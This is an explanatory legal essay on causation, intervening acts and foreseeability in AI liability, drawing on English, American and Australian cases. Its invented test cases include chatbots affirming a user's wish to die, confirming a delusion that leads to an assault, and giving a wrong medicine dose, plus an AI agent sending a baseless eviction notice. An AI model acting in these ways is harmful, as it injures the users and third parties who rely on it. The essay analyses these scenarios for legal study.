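# Intervening Acts and Causation in AI Liability

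## Cause in fact, cause in law and the chain between them

Causation is the link between what a defendant did and the harm that followed. A claimant who seeks damages must prove that link, and so must a prosecutor when the crime requires a harmful result, as homicide does. Proof becomes difficult when another person's decision comes between the conduct and the harm, as when a frightened passenger jumps from a moving car or a thief walks in through a door that a workman left open. Lawyers call the later event an intervening act, and defendants have long argued that such an act, rather than their own conduct, caused the harm. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems can make the same argument, because a chatbot's words rarely injure anyone until a person acts on them.

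English and American courts decide causation by asking first whether the defendant's conduct made a difference to what happened, and then whether the connection is close enough to justify liability.

### Two steps and one collision

The first step in establishing causation is to ask whether something was a *factual cause*, or but-for cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. The Ninth Circuit's *10.3 Civil Rights—Title VII—Disparate Treatment—“Because of” Defined*, a model jury instruction for employment discrimination trials, illustrates this step with a car accident. One driver runs a red light, another turns at the same junction without signalling, and the cars collide. Jurors are to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. If the cars would have missed each other had the first driver stopped, running the light is a factual cause. The failure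 to signal may be one too. Most events have several factual causes, so a defendant gains little at this step by pointing to another.

The but-for test fails when two causes are each enough to produce the harm. If two careless people light separate fires, and either fire alone would have burned down the house, neither is a but-for cause, because the house would have burned without it. Courts still hold both people liable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. A more common dispute is whether the harm would have happened anyway. A company may argue that a user in despair would have suffered the same harm without the chatbot, and if the court agrees, the claim usually fails at this stage. A company that argues an intervening act instead grants that the system made a difference, but places responsibility on the user's decision.

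Courts need the second step because factual causes reach very far. Suppose the wrecked cars block the road, a doctor arrives late and a patient dies. The driver who ran the light is a factual cause of that death. An American appeals court considered a similar chain, with a negligently destroyed bridge instead of a blocked road, and thought few judges would impose liability. The US Supreme Court quoted the passage in *Exxon Co., U. S. A. v. Sofec, Inc* (1996) to show why liability has to stop somewhere.

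A *legal cause*, or proximate cause, is a factual cause that the law treats as close enough to the harm to support liability. The US Supreme Court, in *Paroline v. United States* (2014), required "a sufficient connection to the result" and conceded that the idea "defies easy summary". Judges have tried directness, foreseeability, the absence of coincidence and several other formulas, often treating them as synonyms, although the decided cases show that they differ. William Prosser, a leading American scholar of torts (civil wrongs), called the subject "a tangle and a jungle" in 1950, and CALI's *Negligence*, a casebook chapter for law students, still quotes him.

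Lawyers also disagree about whether the second step is a policy judgment described in causal terms or depends on the actual strength of the causal connection. For a new technology such as chatbots, a court that takes the policy view may openly ask who ought to bear the losses, while a court that takes the other view has to find out how much the chatbot contributed.

### When a later act breaks the chain

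An *intervening act* is a human act or event that comes after the defendant's conduct and contributes to the harm. Suppose the second driver leaves the junction with an injured leg, which heals badly because a surgeon makes an ordinary mistake. Months later the driver, knowing the leg is weak, jumps down a flight of stairs and breaks it. Both the surgeon's mistake and the jump are intervening acts. According to CLIC's *Legal causation*, a public guide to Hong Kong law, which draws heavily on English cases, medical treatment relieves the person who caused the first injury only if it is grossly negligent, so the surgeon's mistake would not. The jump would usually relieve that person of liability for the new fracture.

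A *break in the chain of causation* is the legal conclusion that an intervening act relieves the defendant of liability. English lawyers call an act with this effect a *novus actus interveniens*, Latin for a new intervening act, and American lawyers call it a superseding cause. A chatbot user's act almost always intervenes, so the dispute is over whether it relieves the company of liability.

Natural events can break the chain of causation, as when a ship already damaged in a collision meets an overwhelming storm. When a third party intervenes, courts consider how unreasonable the act was, whether anyone could have expected it, and whether the defendant had a duty to guard against it. CLIC explains that a decorator who leaves a house unlocked has to pay when a thief walks in, because the purpose of locking the door was to keep thieves out.

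A claimant who responds reasonably or instinctively to the danger does not break the chain of causation. Courts have made this rule more precise with a range-of-responses test, under which they consider whether the victim's reaction was one that others might expect from a person in that situation. Under another body of law, the outcome depends on whether the later actor made a free, deliberate and informed choice, meaning one made without pressure, with intent and with knowledge of the relevant facts.

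English law sets a high standard for breaking the chain of causation. The claimant's later conduct must "obliterate" the defendant's wrongdoing, a phrase Lord Justice Gross took from a textbook in *Borealis v Geogas* (2010), a contract case. Under his analysis, which is repeated in a later judgment on The National Archives website, the defendant must bring some evidence of a break, but the claimant always bears the burden of proving that the breach caused the loss. According to the legal information service i-law's summary of *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, reasoned that it would be unfair to make wrongdoers pay for damage brought about by an independent cause outside their responsibility.

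A break in the chain of causation ends the claim altogether, as the tanker case before the US Supreme Court shows. A storm tore the *Exxon Houston* from its mooring. Within about an hour the captain had brought the ship to safety. He then went for an hour and a half without having anyone plot its position, turned towards the shore and struck a reef. The trial judge found that he had decided "calmly, deliberately and without the pressure of an imminent peril". Exxon sued the companies that had made and run the mooring for at least a share of its loss. It got nothing, because the captain's extraordinary negligence was a superseding cause, and the trial never decided who was to blame for the mooring.

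Exxon argued that superseding cause was obsolete because courts now use *comparative fault* (contributory negligence in England), which reduces damages by the claimant's share of the blame instead of defeating the claim entirely. The justices unanimously disagreed. They reasoned that courts divide blame only among parties whose fault was a legal cause, so a court must first decide whether the chain was broken. The mooring companies counted 46 states with comparative fault, at least 44 of which had kept superseding cause, and Exxon did not contest these figures. An AI company would therefore benefit far more from a break in the chain than from a finding that the user was partly to blame.

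### Three uses of foreseeability

Arguments about whether the chain of causation was broken soon turn to what was foreseeable, but foreseeability also matters to other parts of a negligence claim. Negligence is liability for carelessness, and the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused harm. *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause* (Zipursky, 2009) distinguishes the roles that foreseeability plays in these elements.

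At the stage of *duty*, foreseeability bears on whether the defendant had to take care towards people like the claimant at all. American judges decide this question, so a ruling that the harm was unforeseeable can end a case before a jury hears it. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars that publishes influential summaries of the law called Restatements, disapproves of using foreseeability to decide duty. Its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, adopted in 2010, excludes foreseeability from duty and places it in breach (Steenson, 2023). Restatements do not bind the courts, so a state may keep its older rule.

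At the *breach* stage, foreseeability helps determine how careful the defendant had to be. Under the formula Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. If spending $1,000 would remove a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $500,000 injury, a reasonable person would spend it, because the expected loss is $5,000. The Restatement limits P and L to what a reasonable person would have foreseen, so a higher risk revealed only in hindsight does not count. But ignorance is not always an excuse, because reasonable care sometimes includes finding out how likely the harm is. In the United States, the jury normally decides whether there was a breach.

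Courts use foreseeability again to decide the *extent of liability*, that is, which of the resulting harms the defendant must pay for. The Restatement instead uses the *scope of the risk*, meaning the kinds of harm whose likelihood made the defendant's conduct wrongful. In the standard example, a father hands his child a loaded gun, and the child drops it on somebody's foot. The father is not liable for the foot injury, because he was careless in risking that the child would fire the gun, and an unloaded gun would have hurt the foot just as much. Zipursky points out that a plain foreseeability test would have made him liable, since anyone could foresee that a child might drop a gun.

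English judges divide the analysis differently. In *Khan v Meadows* (2021), the lead judgment of the UK Supreme Court set out six questions: (1) whether the law compensates for this type of harm; (2) which risks the defendant had a duty to guard against; (3) whether the defendant breached that duty; (4) whether the breach was a factual cause of the harm; (5) whether the harm is connected to the risks identified in question 2; and (6) whether some further reason, such as remoteness or "a different effective cause", bars recovery. An intervening act falls under question 6.

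The facts show why the fifth question is separate. A doctor wrongly led a patient to believe she did not carry the haemophilia gene. The patient later had a son with haemophilia and unrelated autism. She would have ended the pregnancy if she had known the truth. The mistake was therefore a factual cause of the costs of both conditions, but the doctor had to pay only those of haemophilia, the risk the patient had asked about.

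Foreseeability likewise has three separate uses when a company releases a chatbot with few safeguards. Duty concerns whether the company owed care to the people who use the product. Breach concerns whether the danger was likely and serious enough to call for more safeguards. The extent of liability depends on whether the user's injury is the kind of harm that made the release careless, and here a foreseeable reaction by the user will generally not break the chain of causation. At each stage, it is hard to determine how far the company could foresee chatbot behaviour that nobody programmed.

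### Crimes, careless acts and defective products

Criminal courts use the same two steps, and the US Supreme Court has observed that proximate cause is often analysed similarly in crime and tort. But a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, usually including a guilty state of mind, while a negligence claimant has to show only that each element is more likely than not. In serious criminal cases, a jury gives the verdict. In negligence cases, American juries commonly decide breach and causation, whereas in England a judge sitting alone decides nearly all claims.

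Product liability does not require proof of carelessness. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), commercial sellers in the United States are strictly liable for injuries from the foreseeable uses of defective products, whether the defect is in the design, the manufacture or the accompanying information. The claimant must still prove that the defect caused the injury, which leaves room to argue about intervening acts. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly counts software and AI as products, and member states have until December 2026 to write it into national law, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026).

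### The systems and the people around them

A *chatbot* is a program that converses in ordinary language. An *AI agent* also takes actions, such as sending messages or filing documents, often without a person approving each one. Both are now usually *learned systems*, software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than hand-written rules. The *developer* builds the system, the *deployer* offers it to the public or puts it to work, and the *user* interacts with it.

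One company may be both developer and deployer, but the supply chain can also be longer. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, distinguishes model developers, application developers and hosts. The EU's AI Act calls developers "providers", and the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2024) describe how hard it is to separate providers from deployers when one business builds on another's general-purpose model. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* notes that AI has no legal personality in England, so the system itself cannot be a defendant. If a court finds that the chain of causation has broken, the loss stays with the victim unless some other person or company is liable.

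The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) is an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. It characterises AI by its autonomy, and its final statement, published in July 2026, concludes that existing law can largely address AI harms, as SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers only harm that nobody inflicted deliberately.

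Liability for AI harms still requires both cause in fact and cause in law. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a developer or deployer will probably not have to pay for what a bad actor does with its system, except where the system was plainly dangerous or the company ought to have stopped the misuse. It could be liable for harm from AI acting autonomously, unless that harm was unforeseeable. Many cases fit neither description, because a person starts using the program with no plan to hurt anyone and then acts on what it tells them.

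### Five test cases

Five invented cases show how much the human link can vary.

- In the false alarm, a home assistant wrongly announces that the building is on fire. The user runs for the stairs, falls and breaks a hip.
- In the wrong dose, a user asks a chatbot how much of a prescribed medicine to take, and the answer is mistaken. The user follows it and suffers lasting injury.
- In the encouraged suicide, a distressed user tells a chatbot of a wish to die, and the chatbot affirms the wish. The user later dies by suicide.
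- In the deluded attack, a user comes to believe that a neighbour is part of a plot, and a chatbot confirms the belief. The user attacks the neighbour and injures them badly.
- In the false notice, a landlord's AI agent sends a tenant an eviction notice that has no basis. The tenant believes it and reacts in a way that leaves the tenant or somebody else hurt.

This section assumes that none of these injuries would have happened without the system's output. The user with the broken hip had seconds to decide, while the user who took the wrong dose could have phoned a pharmacist. The neighbour never spoke to the chatbot, and the tenant never chose to deal with an AI agent. In which of the five cases, if any, does the human act break the chain between the company and the harm? Does it matter that nobody at the company wrote the words?

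## Frightened and unreasonable reactions by the victim

Courts developed the law on panic mostly in criminal trials where the victim had died or been injured while fleeing the defendant. Nobody had pushed these victims into a river or out of a car, so the defence could argue that they had caused their own deaths or injuries. English judges have rejected that argument since at least the 1840s, provided that the victim's reaction was in some sense normal. They have described "normal" in several ways, and the differences matter for the user in the false alarm, who broke a hip running from a nonexistent fire.

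### From a river to a moving car

In *R v Pitts* (1842), a man drowned in a river, possibly after entering the water to escape an attack. Mr Justice Erskine told the jury that a person can throw himself into a river without doing so voluntarily, because force may act on the mind as well as on the body. The attacker is guilty of the killing if the victim feared immediate violence with good reason and jumping was a step that a reasonable man might take. It need not have been the only way to escape.

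In *R v Curley* (1909), a man ran at the woman he lived with, meaning to hit her, and she jumped from a window and died. A jury convicted him of manslaughter. The Court of Criminal Appeal upheld the conviction because his unlawful act had contributed to the jump.

The modern test comes from *R v Roberts* (1971). A 21-year-old woman left a party at three in the morning in the car of a man she had not met before. According to e-lawresources' *R v Roberts*, a summary for law students, he drove the wrong way, stopped in a remote place and made sexual advances, which she refused. He then drove off at speed and made further advances. When he tried to take off her coat, she jumped out of the moving car and spent three days in hospital with concussion and grazes. The jury convicted him of assault occasioning actual bodily harm, an assault that causes injury. He appealed, arguing that he had neither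 intended nor foreseen any injury.

The appeal failed. According to another summary, *Regina v Roberts*, the test was whether someone could reasonably have foreseen the jump as a consequence of what Roberts was saying and doing, not whether he foresaw it himself. Lord Justice Stephenson, borrowing a word from Roberts's defence, said that a "daft" or very surprising reaction breaks the chain of causation if a reasonable person could not have predicted it. Lady Justice Sharp (2018) quotes this passage at length in *Wallace, R v*, a murder appeal.

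Stephenson's test in *Roberts* differs from Erskine's in *Pitts* because unreasonable behaviour can be foreseeable. Suppose a terrified passenger grabs the steering wheel instead of opening the door. A reasonable person might never do that, so the chain of causation could break under *Pitts*. It probably would not break under *Roberts*, since anyone can foresee that a terrified passenger may do something foolish.

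In *R v Williams and Davis* (1992), three men picked up a hitchhiker who, according to LawTeacher's *R v Williams and Davies* (2018), was on his way to the Glastonbury festival. He jumped from the car at about 30 miles an hour and died of head injuries. Prosecutors said the men had been trying to rob him. The jury acquitted one man and convicted the other two of robbery and manslaughter.

Lord Justice Stuart-Smith said that the victim's conduct had to be proportionate to the threat. Under the range-of-responses test, jurors should consider whether the jump was "within the range of response which might be expected" from a victim in that situation, bearing in mind any particular characteristic of the victim and the fact that people act without thinking "in the agony of the moment". As in *Roberts*, a daft reaction still breaks the chain of causation, but jurors now have to consider the victim's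 position as well as what a sensible onlooker would predict.

The Court of Appeal nevertheless quashed the convictions. Sharp explains that the evidence of a joint plan to rob bore equally on all three men, so the jury must have wrongly used one man's statement against another. The manslaughter convictions depended on the robbery, so the court quashed them too. e-lawresources' *R v Williams & Davis* adds that there was almost no evidence of what the threat had been. The prosecution had asked the jury to infer how serious it was from the hitchhiker's jump. That reasoning is circular, because the jury cannot measure the reaction against the threat if the reaction is the only evidence of the threat. When an AI company's servers hold a record of what the system told the user and when, a court can measure the user's reaction against that record instead.

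### The fear and the flight

A victim's reaction can be unreasonable in two ways. The fear itself may be unreasonable, as when a passenger jumps out of a car because the driver has taken a detour around roadworks. Or the fear may be justified but the response unreasonable, as when a driver threatens to slap a passenger at the next stop and the passenger jumps out on a motorway. Erskine required both the fear and the leap to be reasonable. Stuart-Smith compared the response with the threat, which mainly addresses the second kind of case but also bears on the first, since a threat that barely exists can hardly justify any dangerous response.

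A mistaken fear can still be reasonable. If a robber points an unloaded gun at a shopkeeper, the shopkeeper is in no danger of being shot but has good reason to run. The user in the false alarm is in the same position, because the announcement gave them good reason to fear a fire that did not exist.

The High Court of Australia divided over these points in *Royall v R* (1991). A young woman fell to her death from the bathroom window of a sixth-floor flat during a violent quarrel with Royall, the man she lived with. The prosecution gave the jury three possibilities: he pushed her, she fell while avoiding a blow, or she jumped to escape him. The jury convicted him of murder, and the High Court dismissed his appeal.

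Chief Justice Mason focused on the victim's fear. In his view, if the accused gives the victim a well-founded fear of physical harm, and trying to escape is a natural consequence, the accused causes the injuries suffered in the escape. Justices Toohey and Gaudron also considered the flight itself, and would let a jury find that the chain of causation was broken if the victim had overreacted to the threat. Justice McHugh, like Justice Brennan, relied on foreseeability. He observed that people facing violence do not always think rationally, and he treated irrational conduct as one factor in deciding what a reasonable person could have foreseen.

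The choice between these approaches decides some cases. If a victim has every reason to be afraid but picks a wildly dangerous way out when a safe one is available, Mason's approach favours the victim, while Toohey and Gaudron's gives the defence an argument. Trial judges in New South Wales now receive guidance closer to Toohey and Gaudron. *Causation*, a chapter of the Judicial Commission of NSW's handbook for those judges, last reviewed in April 2024, cites *Royall* for the question whether the victim responded to the threat "in an unreasonable or irrational manner". Read literally, that is harder on victims than the English wording, because much irrational behaviour falls within the range that one might expect from a frightened person.

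Foreseeability has since become somewhat less important in Australian homicide law. *Swan v The Queen* (2020) concerned a man whose quality of life collapsed after an assault. He later broke his thigh bone and did not have surgery that might have saved him. The High Court of Australia had to decide whether a jury could convict an attacker of murder on the basis that the man's poor quality of life had led to the decision not to operate. According to LSJ's *Homicide and causation: the High Court decision in Swan v The Queen*, the convictions stood even though nobody suggested that the attackers could have foreseen what happened later. *Swan* was not an escape case, and the New South Wales handbook still sets out a separate question for those cases.

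### The stagecoach passenger

The civil rule is older than any of these criminal decisions. In *Jones v Boyce* (1816), a passenger was riding on the outside of a stagecoach when a defective rein broke and one of the horses became unmanageable. The coachman steered to the side of the road. The passenger thought the coach was about to overturn, jumped off and broke his leg. The coach did not overturn, so he would have been safe if he had stayed on.

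He sued the coach's proprietor. Lord Ellenborough told the jury that a defendant who forces someone to choose between dangers is responsible for what follows, even if the choice turns out badly. The jurors had to decide whether the jump was a prudent precaution for self-preservation, given how things looked at the time. If the passenger had rashly imagined a danger that did not exist, he could recover nothing. The jury awarded him £300.

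*Jones v Boyce* is a closer match for AI liability than *Roberts* in one respect. The proprietor, who threatened nobody and was not driving, was at fault for sending out a coach with bad equipment, and the frightening event came later, when the equipment failed.

The home assistant caused the user's fear in the false alarm, whereas Lord Ellenborough's warning about imaginary dangers described a passenger whose own rashness caused the fear. The warning could still count against the user because there was no fire, but people install such devices to hear about dangers they cannot yet see, and a user who stopped to look for flames before leaving would be using the device badly.

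### Building the analogy

A user of an AI system can rely on the escape cases by analogy only if four things are true: the system's output counts as the company's conduct, that conduct was wrongful, the user acted in response to it, and the response was within the expected range. If any of these is false, the company may still be liable on another basis.

*The output as the company's conduct.* Roberts spoke and acted for himself, but a home assistant is a learned system, and no employee chose the words "the building is on fire". The system cannot be sued, but a claimant can try to treat the announcement as the company's own statement, much as a shop is responsible for the sign in its window. The safer course is to identify the company's conduct as releasing or maintaining a system prone to false alarms. The announcement then corresponds to the broken rein in *Jones v Boyce*, a failure that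 follows from an earlier fault. The claimant must then prove both that the release or maintenance of the system led to the announcement and that the announcement led to the fall.

Wrongfulness took no effort to prove in *Roberts*, since the jury had found an assault. In the false alarm case, it is likely to be the hardest premise for the user to prove. Every alarm sometimes goes off for no reason, and a detector adjusted never to do so would miss real fires. An announcement is therefore not careless merely because it was false.

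Judge Learned Hand's formula compares the burden of a precaution with the expected loss, so its result depends heavily on the error rate. Suppose that a company has assistants in a million homes, that one home in a thousand gets a false fire announcement each year, and that one false announcement in ten thousand leads to a serious injury costing £100,000. The expected loss across all the homes is then £10,000 a year. The formula would require a repair costing £5,000 a year but not one costing £50,000. If the fault affected half the homes each year, the expected loss would be £5 million, and a company that left it alone would have little excuse. Any delay that the repair causes in announcing real fires counts as part of the burden. In a product liability claim, the user would instead have to show that the false alarm resulted from a defect.

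The user must have acted because of the output. In the false alarm, this is obvious from the timing, and the device's log should confirm it. It is harder to establish after weeks of conversation, when the user has also been talking to friends, reading and sleeping badly. *Roberts* gives such a claimant some help. *Wallace* called the attempt to remove the woman's coat "the last straw", and the Court of Appeal considered everything that Roberts had said and done, including the earlier advances. On that approach, a claimant could rely on a series of messages even if none would have been enough alone.

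The criminal cases are most useful for deciding whether a victim's reaction fell within the expected range, because they list what a court should consider: the seriousness of the apparent danger, the time available, the victim's characteristics and the effect of panic. But those cases dealt with defendants who could see their victims. Roberts knew that he had a young woman alone in his car at night, whereas a company does not know whether a given announcement will reach a firefighter or somebody with a panic disorder.

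The company knows that it will eventually reach both kinds of people. A reaction that one person in a thousand would have is surprising in a single passenger, but among a million users the company should expect about a thousand people who would react that way. Stuart-Smith's wording concerns the individual victim in the situation, so high sales alone do not make every rare reaction an expected one, but the wording does let a jury consider the user's characteristics. A company whose assistant stores the user's age, medication reminders and hospital appointments would have trouble claiming that the user's frailty was unexpected.

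Elvin (2017), in *Causation and Legal Responsibility*, describes the maxim in English criminal law and tort that a defendant must take the victim as found. The maxim clearly covers physical vulnerability. If someone with brittle bones broke a hip where another person would only have bruised it, the company would be liable for the broken hip. How far the maxim also covers beliefs and choices is uncertain, because *R v Blaue* (1975), in which a stabbed woman refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds, appears to conflict with *Roberts*. The criminal law scholar J. C. Smith thought that a defendant did not have to take a "daft" victim as he found him.

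### No assault, no crime and often no fear

A company's lawyers would probably begin by arguing that a developer has threatened nobody. *Pitts*, *Curley*, *Roberts* and *Royall* all involved violence or attempted violence, and judges are reluctant to let a violent man blame his victim for fleeing clumsily. In *Blaue*, Lord Justice Lawton confined his statement of the rule to "those who use violence on other people".

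*Jones v Boyce* answers most of this objection. The proprietor was at worst careless, and the passenger still recovered for an injury he suffered by jumping. The wrongful conduct in *Roberts* was an assault, but in a civil claim negligence or a product defect can take its place. The victim may not get the same benefit of the doubt, however. In a discussion that Sharp quotes, Smith considered an elderly man who took his own life after dishonest builders had cheated him out of £4,000. A coroner held that the builders had unlawfully killed him, but Smith doubted whether suicide was within the range of responses to be expected from a victim of such conduct. The builders' dishonesty caused real distress but put nobody in immediate physical danger. A court is likely to accept a narrower range of dangerous reactions the further a company's conduct is from making someone fear for their life.

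A company could also object that tests from criminal trials have no place in a claim for damages. In the criminal case *R v Dear* (1996), Lord Justice Rose observed that civil judges had struggled for a century with intervening acts and foreseeability, and said that it would be "a retrograde step" to bring those fine distinctions into criminal law. He reasoned that criminal courts do not divide up blame, and that jurors should use common sense to decide whether the defendant's act was an operating and significant cause. The UK Supreme Court has also said that the meaning of causation depends heavily on context.

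But Rose was protecting criminal juries from civil complications. He gave no reason why a civil judge should ignore a sensible description of panic just because it came from a criminal case. Civil law also has its own authority, *Jones v Boyce*, which came 26 years before *Pitts*, so a claimant can treat the later cases as illustrations of a rule civil courts already had. The appeal to common sense is not much better than either set of tests. Elvin quotes Lord Hoffmann's complaint that judges sometimes invoke common sense to avoid explaining their reasons.

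The test works differently in civil and criminal trials. A civil claimant needs less proof than a prosecutor, so facts that satisfy a civil judge may not convince a criminal jury. A civil court can also reduce damages when the claimant is partly to blame. In 1816 such a claimant normally recovered nothing, so Lord Ellenborough's jury had to choose between awarding the passenger £300 and awarding him nothing. A court today could find that a user reacted clumsily, hold that the chain of causation was intact, and take a fifth off the award, which gives judges less reason to call a reaction daft.

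The most serious objection is that chatbots persuade, reassure, flatter and advise people but seldom frighten them. The escape cases excuse victims because terrified people have almost no time to choose, which is what Erskine meant by force acting on the mind. Someone who reads an answer on a phone, thinks about it overnight and acts in the morning is not in a similar position.

One reply is that mistake, like fear, can undermine a choice. The Judicial Commission of NSW quotes a sentence from the High Court of Australia's *Burns v The Queen* (2012), under which the law does not treat a sane adult's act as someone else's unless there was "intimidation, mistake or other vitiating factor". A user who acts on false information from a chatbot acts under a mistake, and if the company is responsible for the information, the user's act need not count as fully the user's own.

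This reply has some weight, but only for some users. The exception in that sentence does not specify how serious the mistake must be or who must have caused it. In *Burns* itself, the High Court quashed the manslaughter conviction of a woman who had taken part in supplying methadone to a man who died from its effect combined with another drug. The reply also does not help a user whom a chatbot encourages without telling them anything false. That user has to rely on other arguments about whether the choice was free.

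The range-of-responses test therefore suits outputs that warn of danger and call for quick action. The false alarm is the clearest example, and the false notice may be another if the tenant panics on reading that eviction is imminent. The test is a poor fit for the wrong dose, since the user was calm and had time to telephone a pharmacist. It could be extended to that case because following medical advice is an expected response, but the allowance for panic would then be irrelevant.

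### The false alarm with two endings

Suppose the assistant announces at two in the morning that the building is on fire and tells everyone to leave. The user, who is 70 and lives on the third floor, hurries down a dark staircase without stopping for her glasses, falls and breaks a hip. Suppose also that the company had known for months about a fault that caused such announcements and had put off a cheap repair.

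All four premises hold. On these facts, the company was careless to leave a known fault in a product that people rely on in emergencies. According to the log, she got up within seconds of the announcement. She hurried downstairs, as the assistant told her to, and forgetting one's glasses is the kind of mistake Stuart-Smith had in mind when he referred to the agony of the moment. Her fear was mistaken but entirely reasonable. A court should find the chain of causation intact and would have little reason to reduce her damages.

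Now suppose the same announcement comes at noon to a healthy man of 30 standing beside the open front door. He neither sees nor smells smoke. Instead of walking out, he climbs four flights of stairs to the roof, tries to jump to the next building and breaks both legs.

The company is as careless as before, and the man would not have gone up to the roof without the announcement. His fear was also reasonable, at least for the first few seconds, but his response was not. He had a safe exit within reach, he went towards the supposed fire, and climbing four flights gave him time to think. Under *Roberts*, this is the kind of daft reaction that nobody could be expected to foresee, and Toohey and Gaudron would let a jury call it an overreaction. Mason's approach is the most favourable to him, but he would still have to show that running to the roof was an attempt to escape. The chain of causation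 would probably break, and he would recover nothing.

Small changes to the facts could reverse that result. If steam from a burst pipe had filled the hall and he had mistaken it for smoke, going up would look much less strange. If he were seven years old, few people would expect him to choose a sensible exit. And if the assistant had told him to go to the roof, the company could hardly argue that nobody would expect him to go there.

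## Free, deliberate and informed choices

The range-of-responses test is of little use when a user had time to think. For calm decisions, English criminal courts start instead from the rule that a person's free, deliberate and informed act breaks the chain of causation, even if the act was clearly foreseeable.

### Giving reasons and causing acts

The wording comes from the Oxford legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They wrote that such an act normally relieves an earlier actor of criminal responsibility if the second person "intends to exploit the situation created by the first" and the two are not acting together. Suppose a man tells a shopkeeper that he is going to stab his own brother, and the shopkeeper sells him a knife. Although the shopkeeper can foresee the stabbing, on Hart and Honoré's view only the customer causes the wound. The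 shopkeeper may still be guilty of helping.

The rule rests on a view of how people influence each other. In a passage reprinted in *Causing trouble* (2007), a post on a New Zealand criminal law blog, the leading English criminal lawyer Glanville Williams contrasted this influence with the way a stove causes a kettle of water to boil. Urging someone to act, promising them a reward or appealing to their duty may make the act much more likely, but they still have to weigh those reasons and can reject them. Williams concluded that the resulting act starts a new chain of causation, whatever happened before.

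This view limits what statistics can prove against an AI company. Suppose a chatbot's agreeable manner raises the share of users who take a dangerous step from one in a thousand to ten in a thousand. Nine out of ten of those users would not have taken the step otherwise, which is strong evidence of factual cause. For Williams, the figures would still show only that the chatbot gave people persuasive reasons, as long as they chose freely and knew what they were doing.

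Hart and Honoré treated inducing someone to do harm, and giving someone the opportunity to do it, as grounds of responsibility separate from causing the harm. On their account, a persuader could therefore still be liable.

### Kennedy and the prepared syringe

The House of Lords endorsed this reasoning in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Middle Temple's *Respondent's Bundle*, prepared for a student mock appeal, reproduces much of the opinion. In September 1996 Marco Bosque, who was drinking in his hostel room, asked another resident, Simon Kennedy, for something to make him sleep. Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to him. Bosque injected himself, returned the syringe and died shortly afterwards. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction twice.

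The prosecution had to show that Kennedy had committed a crime that caused the death. It relied on an 1861 offence, which a person commits by administering a harmful substance to a victim, causing somebody else to administer it, or causing the victim to take it. As an example of the last, Lord Bingham described a person who puts the substance in food that the victim eats unawares. Bosque knew what was in the syringe and decided to use it. The Lords held that "it was his act" and quashed Kennedy's conviction. They ruled that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter on such facts if the user is "a fully informed and responsible adult". They also overruled an earlier decision against a man who had held a belt tight around a drug user's arm during the injection.

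Lord Bingham listed exceptions: the young, people who are not fully responsible for their actions, the vulnerable, and cases of duress, necessity, deception or mistake. Nobody relied on any of these in *Kennedy*, even though Bosque had been drinking. The Lords therefore did not have to decide how much drink, dependence or distress makes a choice unfree, which is the question that matters most for chatbot users.

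### Foreseeable but free

Cherkassky, in *Kennedy and Unlawful Act Manslaughter* (2008), objects that this reasoning does not fit the escape cases. In *Roberts* and *Williams*, the victim's act would have broken the chain of causation only if it was unforeseeable or disproportionate. Kennedy knew exactly what Bosque would do with a full syringe, and injecting oneself is not a strange response to being handed one. Bosque's act therefore did not break the chain under the standard applied to the passenger who jumped from the car.

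She also doubts that Bosque acted independently. Hart and Honoré's rule does not protect people who act in concert, and she sees the two men as engaged in a shared activity, one drug user helping another. Since a death can have several legal causes, she would treat the supply and the injection as combined causes. Yet she accepts that the decision was "no doubt correct" and that it would be futile to call Kennedy the operating cause of death, so her own position is unsettled.

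A judge can reconcile the two sets of cases by asking about freedom before foreseeability. The passenger in *Roberts* had no free choice, so the court then asked whether anyone could have expected her to jump. Bosque chose freely, so the inquiry stopped. In *Wallace*, Sharp quotes a summary from the textbook *Smith and Hogan's Criminal Law* that follows this order for third parties. Their free, deliberate and informed acts relieve the defendant "whether reasonably foreseeable or not", and foreseeability matters only for their other acts. For victims, the summary gives only the range-of-responses test. Cherkassky is right that the courts had not explained how the rules fit together.

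The order of the questions matters a great deal to an AI company. If foreseeability came first, a company whose records showed what users tend to do after certain replies would struggle to argue that the user's act broke the chain of causation. Under *Kennedy*, that knowledge helps the claimant on causation only if the user's choice was not free, deliberate and informed.

### Wallace and the choice nobody should have faced

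In September 2015 Berlinah Wallace threw acid over her former partner, Mark van Dongen. He survived with severe burns, paralysis from the neck down and constant pain. After 14 months in hospital in Bristol he moved to Belgium, where doctors told him the paralysis was permanent. He asked for euthanasia, which Belgian law allows under strict conditions, and doctors ended his life in January 2017. Prosecutors charged Wallace with murder.

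Mrs Justice May, the trial judge, withdrew the murder charge from the jury. The defence accepted that Van Dongen would not have died without the attack. But he could have lived on, the doctors had no duty to end his life, and his decision was the opposite of self-preservation. The doctors' actions would also have been murder in England. She held that proper respect for people acting of their own free will required her to treat his choice and the doctors' actions as breaking the causal link between the attack and his death.

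The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2018. Lady Justice Sharp thought a jury could find that the victim's request was a direct response to his injuries, and not the product of the "free and unfettered volition" that the rule about intervening acts presupposes. He would never have had to make that choice if Wallace had not attacked him. Belgian doctors had confirmed that his request was voluntary and free from external pressure, but Sharp held that this did not settle whether it was voluntary for the purposes of causation. She distinguished *Kennedy* because Bosque had not been responding to extreme circumstances that a wrongdoer had forced on him. She also thought it would be odd if an attacker were responsible for the death of a victim who could still take his own life, but not for the death of one who needed help because he was paralysed.

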